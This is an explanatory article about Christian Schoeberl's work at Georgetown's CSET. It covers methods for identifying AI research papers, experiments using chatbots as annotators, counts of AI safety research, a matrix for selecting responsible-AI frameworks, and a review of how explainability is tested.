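# Christian Schoeberl's Career and Research at Georgetown's CSET

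## Education, role at CSET and co-authors

Christian Schoeberl is a data analyst who studied artificial intelligence (AI) and other emerging technologies at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation in Washington. He earned a master's degree in public policy data analysis at Carnegie Mellon University and then joined CSET, where he rose from data research analyst to senior data research analyst. He worked mostly on measurement questions there, such as which scientific papers count as AI research and how researchers test whether an AI system is explainable. He had left by July 2026, when CSET described him in the past tense on his staff page and no longer listed him in its staff list, *Our Team*.

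Schoeberl was a data research analyst at CSET in mid-2023. The author note in *A Matrix for Selecting Responsible AI Frameworks* (Narayanan and Schoeberl, 2023), published in June, gives him that title and says he worked on AI Assessment, one of CSET's lines of research. *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023), published a month later, gives him the same title. His staff page lists a more senior title, so he was promoted after July 2023.

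CSET does not say on that page where he took his first degree, when he joined or left, or what he did next. The earliest dated item on his page is from October 2022, which suggests that he was at CSET by then. The latest is a November 2025 report on drones, but he may have left before then, because a report can appear well after an author finishes working on it. This one uses a drone database last updated in January 2025.

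### CSET and its data team

CSET is part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service and describes its job as giving decision-makers data-driven analysis of the security implications of emerging technologies. Its founders began planning it in 2018, according to CSET's *Letter from the Executive Director*. In 2024 its researchers published over 80 pieces of analysis and dozens of translations, and gave hundreds of briefings to government officials and industry leaders.

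CSET had more money to spend on data than most policy institutes. In *CSET*, an interview for the newsletter ChinaTalk with the centre's then director, Dewey Murdick, Schneider put the support from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy at more than $10 million a year. That paid for commercial datasets and surveys that most academics could not afford, and for a data team of nine people who worked alongside more than 30 analysts. Murdick said that CSET took no money from governments or corporations and that its funders had no editorial control. Schneider was not fully persuaded, and pointed out that the dynamic is different when nearly all the money comes from one funder. By CSET's count, its holdings have since grown to nearly 60 datasets ready for analysis.

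Murdick also said he wanted data scientists and policy analysts in the same organisation because, in earlier jobs, he had seen gifted scientists do impressive things with data models without knowing which decisions a policymaker could take. To address this, CSET has people belong to one team and work across several. According to CSET, its deputy director of data science, Ronnie-Jade Kinoshita, is responsible for matching the data team's projects to what the analysts need.

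CSET's *Data Research Analyst*, an undated advertisement for the post, describes the role as a bridge between the data and analysis teams. The analyst sits on the data team and reports to its director, but works with a particular line of research. The analyst finds and evaluates data sources, prepares the data, chooses a method for drawing conclusions from it, reviews colleagues' code and analysis, makes charts, and helps to write the report and brief people on it. CSET asked applicants for writing and coding samples, and asked which line of research they could best support. The advertisement describes the post in general, so it is only indirect evidence of the work Schoeberl did.

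In June 2023, Schoeberl worked in CSET's Assessment line of research, which started from the premise that AI systems are, in CSET's words, "failure-prone, unreliable, and opaque". Its researchers studied how such systems could be checked through standards, testing procedures, auditing, certification and regulation. They also studied accidents and harms to learn when systems fail and how to make failures less likely, and looked for places where US policy could encourage safe and reliable use. The same advertisement listed another line, Applications, on how the US government and its allies could use AI effectively. Schoeberl also published on subjects outside Assessment, including research statistics and the drone industry.

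### Publication types and shared data

Most of Schoeberl's publications are data briefs, issue briefs or data snapshots. Data briefs are reports that focus on data analysis, and issue briefs are reports that focus on a policy question. Data snapshots are short analyses that each introduce one of CSET's datasets, usually as part of a series. The two kinds of brief overlap. One of his issue briefs sorts guidance documents into a table, and another analyses citation data on a very large scale.

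Several of these studies use CSET's "merged corpus", a collection of scholarly publications that CSET assembles from several databases, removing duplicates. In July 2023 the sources were Dimensions, Web of Science, Microsoft Academic Graph, China National Knowledge Infrastructure, the preprint repository arXiv, and Papers with Code. The list had changed by 2024, when *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends* (Probasco and Schoeberl, 2024) drew on more than 259 million publications and listed OpenAlex, the Lens and Semantic Scholar among its sources. Each record can also include the authors' institutions, the funders and the number of citations, so analysts can study who is doing the research as well as what it is about.

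CSET sorts the corpus into research clusters, which are groups of papers joined by citation links. Papers that often cite each other usually share a research problem, but some clusters have no single clear topic, according to ETO's *Documentation* for the research cluster dataset. ETO, the Emerging Technology Observatory, is a CSET initiative that publishes data tools for outside users. One of them, the Map of Science, displays the clusters online. Users can look for clusters that are growing quickly or have military funding without having to guess the right keywords.

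The number of clusters on the map has varied. Schoeberl and his co-authors reported more than 120,000 in July 2023, and Probasco and Schoeberl reported nearly 87,000 in December 2024. ETO's later *Documentation* for research and patent clusters gives about 91,000, which ETO forms using citations and the similarity of titles and abstracts. Changes in these totals are therefore weak evidence of changes in science itself.

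### Publications

Schoeberl's staff page lists 21 items under "Related Content", 13 of them data snapshots. CSET does not name authors there, so an entry does not prove that he wrote the item. Five of the 21 items have his name in their bylines. Three are the reports from 2023 and 2024 already named. The fourth is *Putting Explainable AI to the Test*, a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, which CSET credits to Mina Narayanan, Schoeberl and Tim G. J. Rudner. The fifth is *The U.S. Aerial Drone Market*, by Miller, Bresnick and colleagues (2025).

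*AI on AI* (Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham, 2024), a sixth work that Schoeberl co-wrote, is missing from the staff page. It tested whether chatbots could label AI papers as experts do, and appeared on arXiv instead of as a CSET report.

The oldest entries on the page are five snapshots about GitHub, a site where programmers share and jointly develop software. Two of them, CSET's *Popularity != Public Implementation* and *Global GitHub*, have dates on the page. The table lists the dated publications in order.

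| Date | Title | Type | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | *Popularity != Public Implementation* | Data snapshot | Not named on staff page |
| November 2022 | *Global GitHub* | Data snapshot | Not named on staff page |
| June 2023 | *A Matrix for Selecting Responsible AI Frameworks* | Issue brief | Narayanan and Schoeberl |
| July 2023 | *Identifying AI Research* | Data brief | Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham |
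| March 2024 | *AI on AI* | Paper on arXiv | Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham |
| October 2024 | *Funding the AI Cloud*, Part 1 | Data snapshot | Not named on staff page |
| November 2024 | *Funding the AI Cloud*, Parts 2 and 3 | Data snapshots | Not named on staff page |
| December 2024 | *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends* | Issue brief | Probasco and Schoeberl |
| February 2025 | *Putting Explainable AI to the Test* | Report | Narayanan, Schoeberl and Rudner |
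| November 2025 | *The U.S. Aerial Drone Market* | Data brief | Miller, Bresnick, Feldgoise and Schoeberl |

The page gives no dates for the other entries, but it lists the dated ones from newest to oldest, so the rest can be dated roughly by their position. Two snapshots on federal procurement appear on either side of the July 2023 data brief, and they are also next to it in CSET's general list of publications. Four more undated entries fall between that summer and October 2024: two snapshots on export-control data, a data brief on more than 200,000 US government grants for AI research, and a comment that CSET submitted to the Department of Commerce. A brief on competition in the AI market is listed between two parts of the cloud series, both from November 2024, so it probably dates from the same month.

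Another entry on Schoeberl's page, about patents, belongs somewhere between February and November 2025. It refers to a three-part CSET series that began with an introduction to CSET's patent clusters, continued with a part on the National Institutes of Health, and ended with *Artificial Intelligence Patent Clusters*. The page has only one entry for the series, and its description, which also appears on Kinoshita's page, would fit any of the three parts. The entry connects Schoeberl with the series but doesn't show which part he worked on.

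### Co-authors

Schoeberl wrote none of the six signed works alone, and had eight co-authors across them. He is the first author of one, the second author of four and the last of four authors on the drone report. The order of names is weak evidence of who did what, and the author notes in the two 2023 reports list job titles but not each person's contribution, so the findings are best credited to the authors jointly.

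Three people have each co-authored two publications with Schoeberl. Two of them, Autumn Toney and James Dunham, worked with him on identifying AI papers in the scientific literature. Like Schoeberl, Toney was a data research analyst and later a senior one. She is credited as Autumn Toney-Wails on the 2024 paper. According to CSET's *Autumn Toney*, she worked on computer security at the Naval Research Laboratory before CSET and went on to doctoral research at Georgetown in natural language processing, the field of getting computers to handle human language. Dunham was an engineer in the same field at CSET.

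Dunham and Toney had both worked on this problem before they published with Schoeberl. Dunham published on finding AI in scientific text in 2020, with Jennifer Melot and Murdick. Toney wrote about locating AI research on the Map of Science in 2021, and she and Dunham published a method for sorting research papers by field in 2022. Schoeberl was the lead author when the three compared the available methods in 2023, and Toney-Wails led the chatbot study the following year. All three came from the technical side of CSET, so the connection to its policy analysts is least visible in these two works.

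Mina Narayanan is Schoeberl's third repeat co-author. In June 2023 she was a research analyst on the Assessment line, where he was the data research analyst. Their two joint publications, the matrix of responsible-AI frameworks and the review of explainability research, written with Rudner, fall within that line's subject. By July 2026 she was a senior research analyst specialising in AI standards and testing.

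Emelia Probasco, a senior fellow who studies military uses of AI, co-wrote one report with Schoeberl. It proposes a way for an organisation to spot promising research by combining the Map of Science with expert discussion, which they tried on papers with links to the US Department of Defense. In the framework brief eighteen months earlier, Narayanan and Schoeberl thanked Probasco among the colleagues who commented on and reviewed it. They also thanked Catherine Aiken, who in July 2026 was the director of data science and research, the post that data research analysts report to.

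The drone report had the largest team. Kyle Miller is a senior research analyst on CSET's CyberAI project, and Sam Bresnick is a research fellow. Jacob Feldgoise, like Schoeberl, worked in data, and was a senior data research analyst in July 2026. The report covered the range of drones on sale in the United States and the finances of the American companies that make them, which was very different from the testing and standards work CSET had assigned Schoeberl in 2023.

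## How to decide which papers are AI research

There is no agreed list of AI papers. Databases mostly sort research by academic discipline, and AI spans disciplines, so anyone measuring a country's AI research output first has to choose a way to identify the papers. In July 2023, Schoeberl and colleagues compared four methods that policy researchers at CSET and elsewhere had used, to see how much the choice matters.

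### Four methods

The simplest method is to search titles and abstracts for keywords. CSET staff drew up lists of 104 English and 35 Chinese terms in 2019 and 2020. They started with obvious phrases such as "machine learning", looked at which other terms appeared in the same papers, and kept those that tended to appear in relevant ones. The search is easy to run, but the field's vocabulary keeps changing. The English list includes "restricted Boltzmann machine", an older kind of neural network, but not "transformer" or "large language model".

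The fields-of-study method uses a classification of science from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database that closed in 2021. The classification has 19 broad disciplines, and computer science alone has 34 subfields, including artificial intelligence and machine learning. A program turns each paper's text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for Wikipedia articles about each field and the academic sources they cite, then measures how close the paper is to each field. Schoeberl and colleagues counted a paper as AI if artificial intelligence or machine learning was among its three closest subfields. The method also lets analysts combine fields, for example to find AI papers about biology.

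The third method, the arXiv classifier, learns from the subject tags that researchers choose when they post their papers on arXiv. Volunteer editors review these tags. The team treated six of the 40 computer science tags as AI: artificial intelligence, computation and language, computer vision, machine learning, multiagent systems and robotics. They then took SPECTER, a language model already trained on scientific papers, and trained it further to predict whether a paper has one of the six tags. This way, CSET doesn't have to write its own definition of AI, and it can retrain the model as researchers' use of the tags changes. However, the classifier only works on English text.

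The last method classifies whole research clusters. The team ran an older version of the arXiv classifier, from 2019, on the English papers in each cluster and the keyword search on the Chinese ones. If most of these papers were classified as AI, the team counted every paper in the cluster as AI. This method can include papers in other languages because citation links place them in clusters. But it also misses AI papers in mainly medical clusters and includes papers on other subjects in AI clusters.

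### How much the methods disagree

The team applied all four methods to 72.6 million publications from CSET's merged corpus, all from 2010 or later and with at least one citation link. The cluster method found the fewest AI papers, 1.7 million. Keyword search found 2.5 million, and the other two methods found 2.7 million each.

The arXiv classifier and the fields of study method identified almost the same number of AI papers, but only 56% of the papers were the same. About 5 million papers counted as AI under at least one of the four methods. Nearly half of those counted under only one method, and about 595,000 counted under all four.

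The choice of method also changes how countries compare. The share of AI papers with an author at a US institution was 13 or 14% whichever method the team used, but the Chinese share ranged from 35% with clusters to 44% with keywords. Papers with a Chinese institution outnumbered those with an American one by about 3.4 to 1 under keyword search and about 2.7 to 1 under clusters. Someone comparing a keyword count from one report with a cluster count from another could easily mistake the difference in method for a real change in research output.

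### Precision, recall and F1

Nobody has labelled all 72.6 million papers by hand, so these results don't show which method is right. To find out, the team used arXiv papers, which experts had already labelled with tags. The classifier's test set had 234,353 of these papers, of which 37,136 had an AI tag.

Recall is the share of the AI papers that a method finds. The classifier's recall was 87%, so it found about 32,300 of the 37,136 and missed about 4,800. Precision is the share of the papers it flags that really are AI. This was 89%, so it also flagged about 4,000 papers that were not AI. F1 combines the two:

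F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The classifier's F1 was 88%. F1 is low when either precision or recall is low. A program that flagged every paper in the test set would have 100% recall but 16% precision, so its F1 would be only 27%.

The team also tested the methods on 88,305 papers from 13 leading AI conferences since 2010, reasoning that any good method should find nearly all of them. The table gives the main results.

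| Method | AI papers in merged corpus | Chinese share | Recall on conference papers | Precision on arXiv | Recall on arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 2.49 million | 44% | 50% | 79% | 62% |
| Fields of study | 2.72 million | 41% | 44% | 80% | 64% |
| arXiv classifier | 2.71 million | 38% | 81% | 89% | 87% |
| Research clusters | 1.73 million | 35% | 76% | 89% | 72% |

Schoeberl and colleagues recommended the arXiv classifier for English papers. It had an advantage in these tests because its training data included many of the conference papers, and the correct answers on arXiv were the same kind of tags it had learned to predict. The cluster method shared some of this advantage, since it relied on the 2019 version of the classifier. But the classifier had not been trained on the papers in its arXiv test set, and its recall there was still 25 points higher than that of keyword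 search. Keyword search also missed half of the papers from the field's leading conferences.

Some of the misses were not clearly mistakes. For example, the classifier rejected a 2013 World Wide Web conference paper on Silk Road, an anonymous online marketplace. A method would have to label that paper as AI research to get a perfect score.

A bigger uncertainty is the classifier's precision outside arXiv, since the 89% figure describes only arXiv. In the test, the classifier wrongly flagged about 2% of the non-AI papers. At that rate, it would wrongly flag more than a million papers in the merged corpus, where it flagged only 2.7 million in total. The true number is probably much lower, because arXiv is full of mathematics, physics and computer science, which are easier to confuse with AI than most of science is.

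For studies that cover both languages, the team advised using the classifier on English text and keyword search on Chinese text. They accepted two different standards in one count for the sake of better results. They had not tested the Chinese keywords on Chinese papers, though, and because the English keywords had performed poorly, they recommended careful manual review. The advice is also harder to follow now. ETO says it has lost access to some sources of Chinese publications and that the corpus covers them less well than it used to.

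### Chatbots as annotators

The classifier depends on arXiv's tags, and most scientific fields have nothing comparable. Having experts read thousands of abstracts is expensive, so in March 2024 Toney-Wails and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 could do the labelling. Both models are long out of date, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

The team gave each model the title and abstract of an arXiv paper and asked whether the paper was AI research. They tried nine prompts, which combined three roles (reader, researcher and subject-matter expert) with three sets of instructions. The shortest instructions asked for a label and a probability. The second set added that some papers might be in science or engineering but not exactly AI, and told the model to choose "AI" only if it was confident. The third also explained what the probability score should mean.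 GPT-3.5 labelled 5,000 papers, but GPT-4 cost about 20 times as much and labelled only 2,500.

The role made almost no difference, but the warning about borderline papers helped GPT-3.5 a lot. GPT-3.5 agreed with arXiv's tags on 76 to 79% of papers with the shortest instructions, and on 91 or 92% with the longer ones. GPT-4 scored between 91 and 94% on every prompt. The team wrote that both models reached 94%, but GPT-3.5's best score in their detailed results is 92%. Their arXiv-trained classifier reached 96%.

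High accuracy is easy to reach here because only 16% of the papers in the full arXiv dataset are AI research. A program that always answered "non-AI" would be right 84% of the time. If the sample had the same mix, GPT-3.5 with the shortest instructions was less accurate than such a program.

Toney-Wails and colleagues also raised the possibility that GPT-4 had memorised some answers. Its answers matched the tags on 98% of papers tagged as artificial intelligence and 99% of those in arXiv's main machine learning category, but on only 84% of robotics papers. arXiv is public, so GPT-4 may have been trained on the papers and their tags. The team didn't investigate this in depth, though they could have checked with papers that appeared after OpenAI had finished training the model.

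Labelling a whole database with a chatbot would have cost too much, so they had GPT label a sample of about 76,000 papers from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and trained SPECTER on those labels to make a new classifier. It scored 82% on papers from the 13 AI conferences, compared with 73% for the classifier trained on arXiv tags.

That result is weaker than it looks. Every paper in the conference set counted as AI, so "accuracy" there just meant recall, and a program that called everything AI would have scored 100%. The GPT-trained classifier also seems to have applied the AI label too readily. On its own test set it had a recall of 92% but a precision of only 70%, which means that of the papers it flagged as AI, GPT had labelled three in ten as non-AI. (AI papers were much rarer in that test set than in the arXiv one, which makes high precision harder to reach.) Two conferences,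 on information retrieval and the web, supplied only 7% of the conference papers but more than a quarter of the classifier's gain on them. The Silk Road study appeared at one of these, so some of the extra papers may not be AI by most people's definition.

The new classifier may still have learned something useful. It trained on fewer than 1,300 AI papers, compared with more than 173,000 for the arXiv-trained one, but its non-AI examples came from all of science. The team thought this range could help a classifier handle unfamiliar papers. Testing whether the new classifier is better overall would require an expert-labelled set of AI and non-AI papers from outside arXiv.

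The arXiv-trained classifier did not get worse between 2023 and 2024, although its score fell from 81% to 73%. The two publications give the same test-set size, precision and recall for it on arXiv, so it seems to be the same model or nearly so. Both scores cover the same conferences, but the 2023 set has 88,305 papers and the 2024 set about 50,800. Only the 73% score can be fairly compared with the GPT-trained classifier's 82%.

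### Later classifiers and counts

CSET kept arXiv's tags as the basis for its AI label. According to ETO, CSET now uses SPECTER models trained on arXiv data to tag papers on AI, computer vision, language processing, robotics and cybersecurity. The documentation cites the chatbot paper for changes to the AI classifier, such as the move to SPECTER. It also lists Schoeberl as a contributor to the merged corpus, for "article classifier development", but doesn't specify which classifiers he worked on.

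For newer topics, CSET went further with chatbots than the 2024 experiment had. In *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to find papers on large language models and on chip design and fabrication. They had the model summarise each paper in one sentence and then classify the summary, which needed far fewer hand-labelled papers than training a classifier would have. Checked against hand-labelled papers, the method had 88% precision and 100% recall for language model papers, and 86% precision and 73% recall for chip papers. ETO's staff, announcing the two topics in *New features*, judged the results about as reliable as those of CSET's earlier methods.

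The arXiv classifier still matters because CSET runs Gemini only on papers in related areas. A paper on language models first has to count as AI, so if the arXiv classifier misses it, CSET never runs Gemini on it.

Some current figures rely on this approach. In 2026, ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reported over 130,000 English-language papers about large language models from 2019 to 2024. Aiken and colleagues had found 58,764 on "LLM development" since 2010. Some of the increase will be 2024 papers that the databases had not yet picked up, and some may come from CSET's updates to its data rather than from growth.

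ETO itself warns that its topic counts are estimates.

People outside Georgetown have also used CSET's counts. Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025), a dataset behind the site's public charts, still used CSET's figures for English and Chinese papers in its October 2025 update.

Stanford University's AI Index, a widely read annual survey of the field, now counts AI publications itself. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) explains that earlier editions relied on outside providers with different data and methods. The Index switched to OpenAlex and a program that matches titles and abstracts to a large list of computer science topics. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses the same method, so the current publication counts do not come from CSET.

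The two organisations get quite different totals. Stanford's highest annual count so far was about 258,000 AI papers, in 2024. ETO's 2026 figures imply roughly 2 million English-language AI papers over six years, or more than 300,000 a year on average. One likely reason is that Stanford counts only papers that OpenAlex labels as computer science, while CSET looks for AI papers in every discipline.

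### Counting AI safety papers

AI safety is even harder to define than AI, and arXiv has no tag for it. ETO wrote its own definition, which covers research on making AI systems do their intended job in real use with few harmful side effects. The definition is deliberately broad and includes work on explaining AI decisions, reducing bias, resisting malicious inputs and aligning systems with human values. It excludes most privacy research, and public policy papers are less likely to qualify.

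ETO staff then labelled 2,806 papers by hand. Other CSET researchers, working from the same definition, independently labelled 256 of them and agreed with ETO's labels 75% of the time. ETO used the labels and 83 simple rules, most based on keywords, dates and similar details, to train a classifier. Its precision was 73% and its recall 80%, both well below the arXiv classifier's scores. A paper counts as AI safety research only if the AI classifier has also flagged it.

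ETO published its first results in *The state of global AI safety research*, which counted about 30,000 safety papers from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. Safety research grew by 315% over that period. AI research as a whole grew by 121%, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 safety papers from 2018 to 2023 and growth of 312%. Safety's share of AI research was still about 2%.

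The newest data cover 2019 to 2024. ETO lists 11,829 safety papers with American authors, 21% of the total, and 6,772 with Chinese authors, or 12%. Both percentages imply a total of about 56,000 papers.

ETO's counts of American safety papers may not be comparable, so the fall in the US share from 40% in the first count to 30% in the second doesn't show that American safety research collapsed. Thirty percent of the second count's 45,000 papers is about 13,500, but the newest data has only 11,829. Replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the number, since ETO also reports that American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. The drop must therefore come at least partly from changes in the data, and ETO did revise how it identifies authors' institutions before the latest update.

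Toner and Acharya (2022) found a smaller share using a different method. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, they used CSET's research clusters to study robustness, interpretability and reward learning. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they found eight clusters with just over 15,000 papers, compared with more than 1.9 million papers in all AI clusters. That is less than 1%. They looked at only three areas and left out safety papers in other clusters, so both estimates can be reasonable.

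Schoeberl is only indirectly connected to the safety count, and there is no good reason to credit him with the 2% estimate. Aiken and colleagues cite his 2023 brief among the sources for CSET's existing topic classifications, which include AI safety, and he helped develop classifiers for the corpus that ETO searched. But the brief is about AI papers in general, and ETO does not name him in the credits for the Research Almanac, where it publishes the safety figures.

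## Choosing responsible-AI frameworks and testing explanations

Schoeberl's two projects with Mina Narayanan were about responsible AI, meaning systems that do what people want with few unwanted risks. In June 2023, Narayanan and Schoeberl sorted 45 published sets of guidance by who could use them and what they cover. In the later project, they and Tim Rudner studied how researchers test whether AI systems are explainable, a goal that such guidance often sets.

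### What counts as a process framework

Narayanan and Schoeberl considered only process frameworks, which they defined as qualitative guidance that sets out systematic, actionable tasks for implementing responsible AI. Implementation includes building a system and supporting its use, for example by maintaining it or giving people a way to complain if it harms them. A template for documenting a dataset and the steps of an audit both qualify, but a list of values such as fairness and accountability does not, because it doesn't set out any tasks.

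Process frameworks are flexible enough that a small team building an image recognition system and a large company with its own testing division can adapt the same one. But many authors don't name an audience, or name one as broad as "AI practitioners", so an organisation with little experience may not know whom to put in charge.

Narayanan and Schoeberl started their search for frameworks with three prominent ones. *Datasheets for Datasets* and *Model Cards for Model Reporting* cover how to document data and trained models, and *FactSheets* covers what suppliers should declare about their AI services. The pair went through the works these three cite and the 50 most-cited works on Google Scholar that cite them. They also searched eight AI newsletters from January 2021 to June 2022 for the word "framework" and added suggestions from colleagues. Because all three initial frameworks are about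 documentation, this search probably found more documentation frameworks than a broader one would have.

They included only free, openly available guidance. They left out lists of principles, technical tools, taxonomies, advice on buying AI, and checklists without clear categories. They also left out regulation and formal standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Many of these standards cost money or are still in development. A company therefore can't use the matrix to find out what the law requires, although one entry, capAI, is a procedure for checking systems against the European Union's AI Act.

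### How the matrix works

The matrix classifies frameworks by user and utility. The users are development and production teams, such as engineers, data scientists and product managers, and governance teams, which are usually executives or owners. Utility has three categories. Components frameworks deal with the parts of a system, such as its data or model. Lifecycle frameworks follow its stages, from design to decommissioning. Characteristics frameworks centre on qualities such as privacy or explainability. A framework can belong to more than one category.

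| Focus of framework | Development and production teams | Governance teams | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristics only | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Components only | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Lifecycle only | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Components and lifecycle | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Components and characteristics | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Lifecycle and characteristics | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 14 | 31 | 45 |

Of the 45 frameworks, 26 cover characteristics, slightly more than the 22 that cover components and the 21 that cover the lifecycle. Frameworks that cover components or the lifecycle usually cover something else too, but 14 cover only characteristics. Narayanan and Schoeberl suspected that so many focus on characteristics because organisations can easily endorse a value without acting on it. They warned that such frameworks leave room for ethics washing, and suggested that anyone writing a new one consider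 components or the lifecycle instead.

Most of the 31 governance frameworks also include tasks for developers, while none of the 14 development frameworks include governance tasks. Frameworks that serve both groups are therefore in the governance column. Three of the four empty combinations are in the development column, but developers can still find lifecycle advice in the governance column.

Narayanan and Schoeberl thought some of the gaps existed because managers rarely have the technical knowledge to analyse a system's components, and because teams often need management's approval before they build, change or retire a system, which makes pure lifecycle frameworks a governance matter. They suggested that an organisation whose needs fall in an empty cell combine existing frameworks, look for new ones or write its own.

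In one of the brief's examples, a data scientist wants to document the datasets behind a machine learning model. People close to the model usually do this work, so she looks only at the development column, which narrows 45 frameworks to 14. She wants guidance on data that also emphasises the design phase, so she chooses the combination of components and lifecycle, which leaves three. One is about testing groups of autonomous agents, which isn't relevant to her task. The other two are *Datasheets for Datasets* and *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*.

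In the brief she picks *Datasheets for Datasets*, but the matrix alone gives her no reason to prefer it to *Towards Accountability*. She needs an appendix for that, where Narayanan and Schoeberl compare the two stage by stage. Both cover why someone needs the dataset, how to design it and how to maintain it. Only *Towards Accountability* has a stage for testing the data, and only *Datasheets* has one for distributing it. If testing matters most to her, she should choose *Towards Accountability*, and if she is building a complete data pipeline, she could combine them.

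The filters can also hide relevant frameworks. The *ABOUT ML Reference Document*, from the non-profit Partnership on AI, also has suggestions for documentation, but she would never see it because it is in the governance column. *Datasheets for Datasets* was one of the three frameworks the search began with. The example demonstrates well how to use the matrix, but it is weak evidence that the matrix helps people find frameworks they would otherwise have missed.

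Some people don't fit into just one of the two teams. The brief also gives the example of a lawyer writing data protection policies, who draws on both columns. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Narayanan added the example of a congressional staffer who needs wording for a privacy bill, and compared the matrix to a table of contents.

### Whether the frameworks work

The matrix directs readers to frameworks but does not show whether their advice is good, because Narayanan and Schoeberl did not test them. They also did not check whether organisations choose better frameworks with the matrix than without it. Most of the list predates the spread of chatbots through ordinary workplaces, although it includes a few documents from after the newsletter search, such as the 2023 risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

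A larger and more recent survey, *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025), did look for evidence of testing. Kuehnert and colleagues narrowed 1,313 papers, plus the contents of five earlier reviews, to 226 responsible-AI tools. They sorted these by nine lifecycle stages and six groups of people, including end-users and affected communities. Only 36.3% of the tools, or about 82, came with any evidence that their creators had checked whether they were usable or effective, and even a hypothetical case study counted as evidence. The researchers warned that untested tools can give organisations a false sense of assurance.

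They also found that most tools were for designers and developers, with few for leaders. This looks like the opposite of the CSET result, where governance frameworks outnumber development ones by more than two to one. Some of the difference comes from what each team collected. Kuehnert and colleagues wanted concrete tools, such as code, questionnaires and detailed guides, and excluded high-level frameworks. They also excluded works that were vague about who should use them, whereas Narayanan and Schoeberl assigned a user themselves. CSET also counted shared frameworks as governance frameworks, which would widen the gap. The two results can both be right, but neither is a good measure of how much help managers have overall.

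Kuehnert and colleagues were more careful about labelling. Two of them independently labelled a sample of the tools, and their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.88 for stages and 0.82 for roles. Narayanan and Schoeberl describe no such check, and another reader might sort some of their frameworks differently. For example, they counted NIST's framework as a lifecycle one because an organisation can carry out its functions at any stage, even though those functions are not tied to particular stages.

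### How researchers test explanations

One framework in the matrix, from Britain's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, helps organisations explain decisions made with AI. An organisation that follows it still has to find out whether its explanations are useful. In *Putting Explainable AI to the Test* (CSET, February 2025), Narayanan, Schoeberl and Rudner reviewed how researchers test this.

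They chose papers on recommendation systems, which suggest things like films, products or jobs and often come with explanations. Companies don't always publish their own tests, so the three relied on the research literature, reasoning that researchers' methods can guide the tests developers adopt. They analysed how each paper described explainability and interpretability and backed up its claims about them.

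Some specialists call a model interpretable if a person can follow its workings directly, and explainable if a separate method gives reasons for its outputs. The papers in the review did not clearly distinguish the two terms. CSET's report sorts the researchers' descriptions into four groups, based on what they refer to: other principles, the system's technical design, the purpose of giving a rationale for a recommendation, or the outcomes the researchers wanted from the system. Two teams can therefore both call their systems explainable and mean different things, and a test that supports one team's claim may be irrelevant to the other's.

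The review identified five ways to evaluate these claims. Case studies typically present a few recommendations with their explanations. In comparative evaluations, researchers measure their system against others. In parameter tuning, they change the system's settings to see how the results change. Surveys collect people's views, and operational evaluations test the system in practice.

In *Report Finds Gaps in AI Explainability Testing, Calls for Stronger Evaluation Standards*, a news post for the audit firm BABL AI, Werner (2025) gives shares for four of the five approaches. Case studies appeared in 88% of the papers, comparative evaluations in 63%, surveys in 19% and operational evaluations in 4%. These shares overlap because many papers combined approaches. At least half must have used both case studies and comparative evaluations, and at least three-quarters had neither a survey nor an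 operational evaluation.

Narayanan, Schoeberl and Rudner distinguished evaluations of system correctness, which check whether researchers built the system to their own specification, from evaluations of system effectiveness, which check whether the system works as intended in the real world. Evaluations of correctness appeared far more often in the papers.

Suppose a streaming service recommends a film "because you watched three heist films", and its designers specified that every explanation must name the films that led to the recommendation. They could test correctness by deleting the heist films from the viewer's history and checking whether the recommendation disappears. Testing effectiveness would require viewers, and the designers could measure whether people who see the explanation choose films they enjoy more or get better at ignoring bad suggestions. The system could easily pass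 the first test and fail the second, because a correct explanation may not be useful to viewers. It could also fail the first and pass the second, if viewers like an explanation that has nothing to do with how the system chose the film.

Work described on AIhub, a website about AI research, shows why the second kind of test matters. The researchers wanted to help people match submitted papers with suitable reviewers. They highlighted similar sentences and phrases in the paper and the reviewer's profile instead of explaining the model's output. In a user study, this worked better than either no explanation or existing methods of explaining the model. Checking the model explanations against their specification would not have revealed that. The team still planned to test the method in more realistic peer review settings, so even a study with people can fall short of an operational evaluation.

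### Advice to policymakers

Governments often say that safe AI should be explainable. The three authors argued that if researchers understand and measure explainability in different ways, policies that promote it may not be effective. They advised policymakers to invest in standards for AI safety evaluations and in a workforce that can judge how well those evaluations work in different contexts. Without a standard, a developer could meet an explainability requirement with a few well-chosen examples, and an official without the right training might accept them.

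The authors did not claim to have shown that this happens. They said more work was needed to see whether the results hold in other research areas and how much researchers' habits influence developers. The second question matters more for policy, because regulators deal with companies' products, and a company may run user tests it never publishes.

### Later evidence on testing with people

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) covers more than 18,000 papers on explainable AI from the Scopus database. Only 0.7% of them, roughly 130, included tests in which people evaluated the explanations. Hosea Siu, a co-author, told MIT Lincoln Laboratory that designers who want people to understand and trust something should test it with those people.

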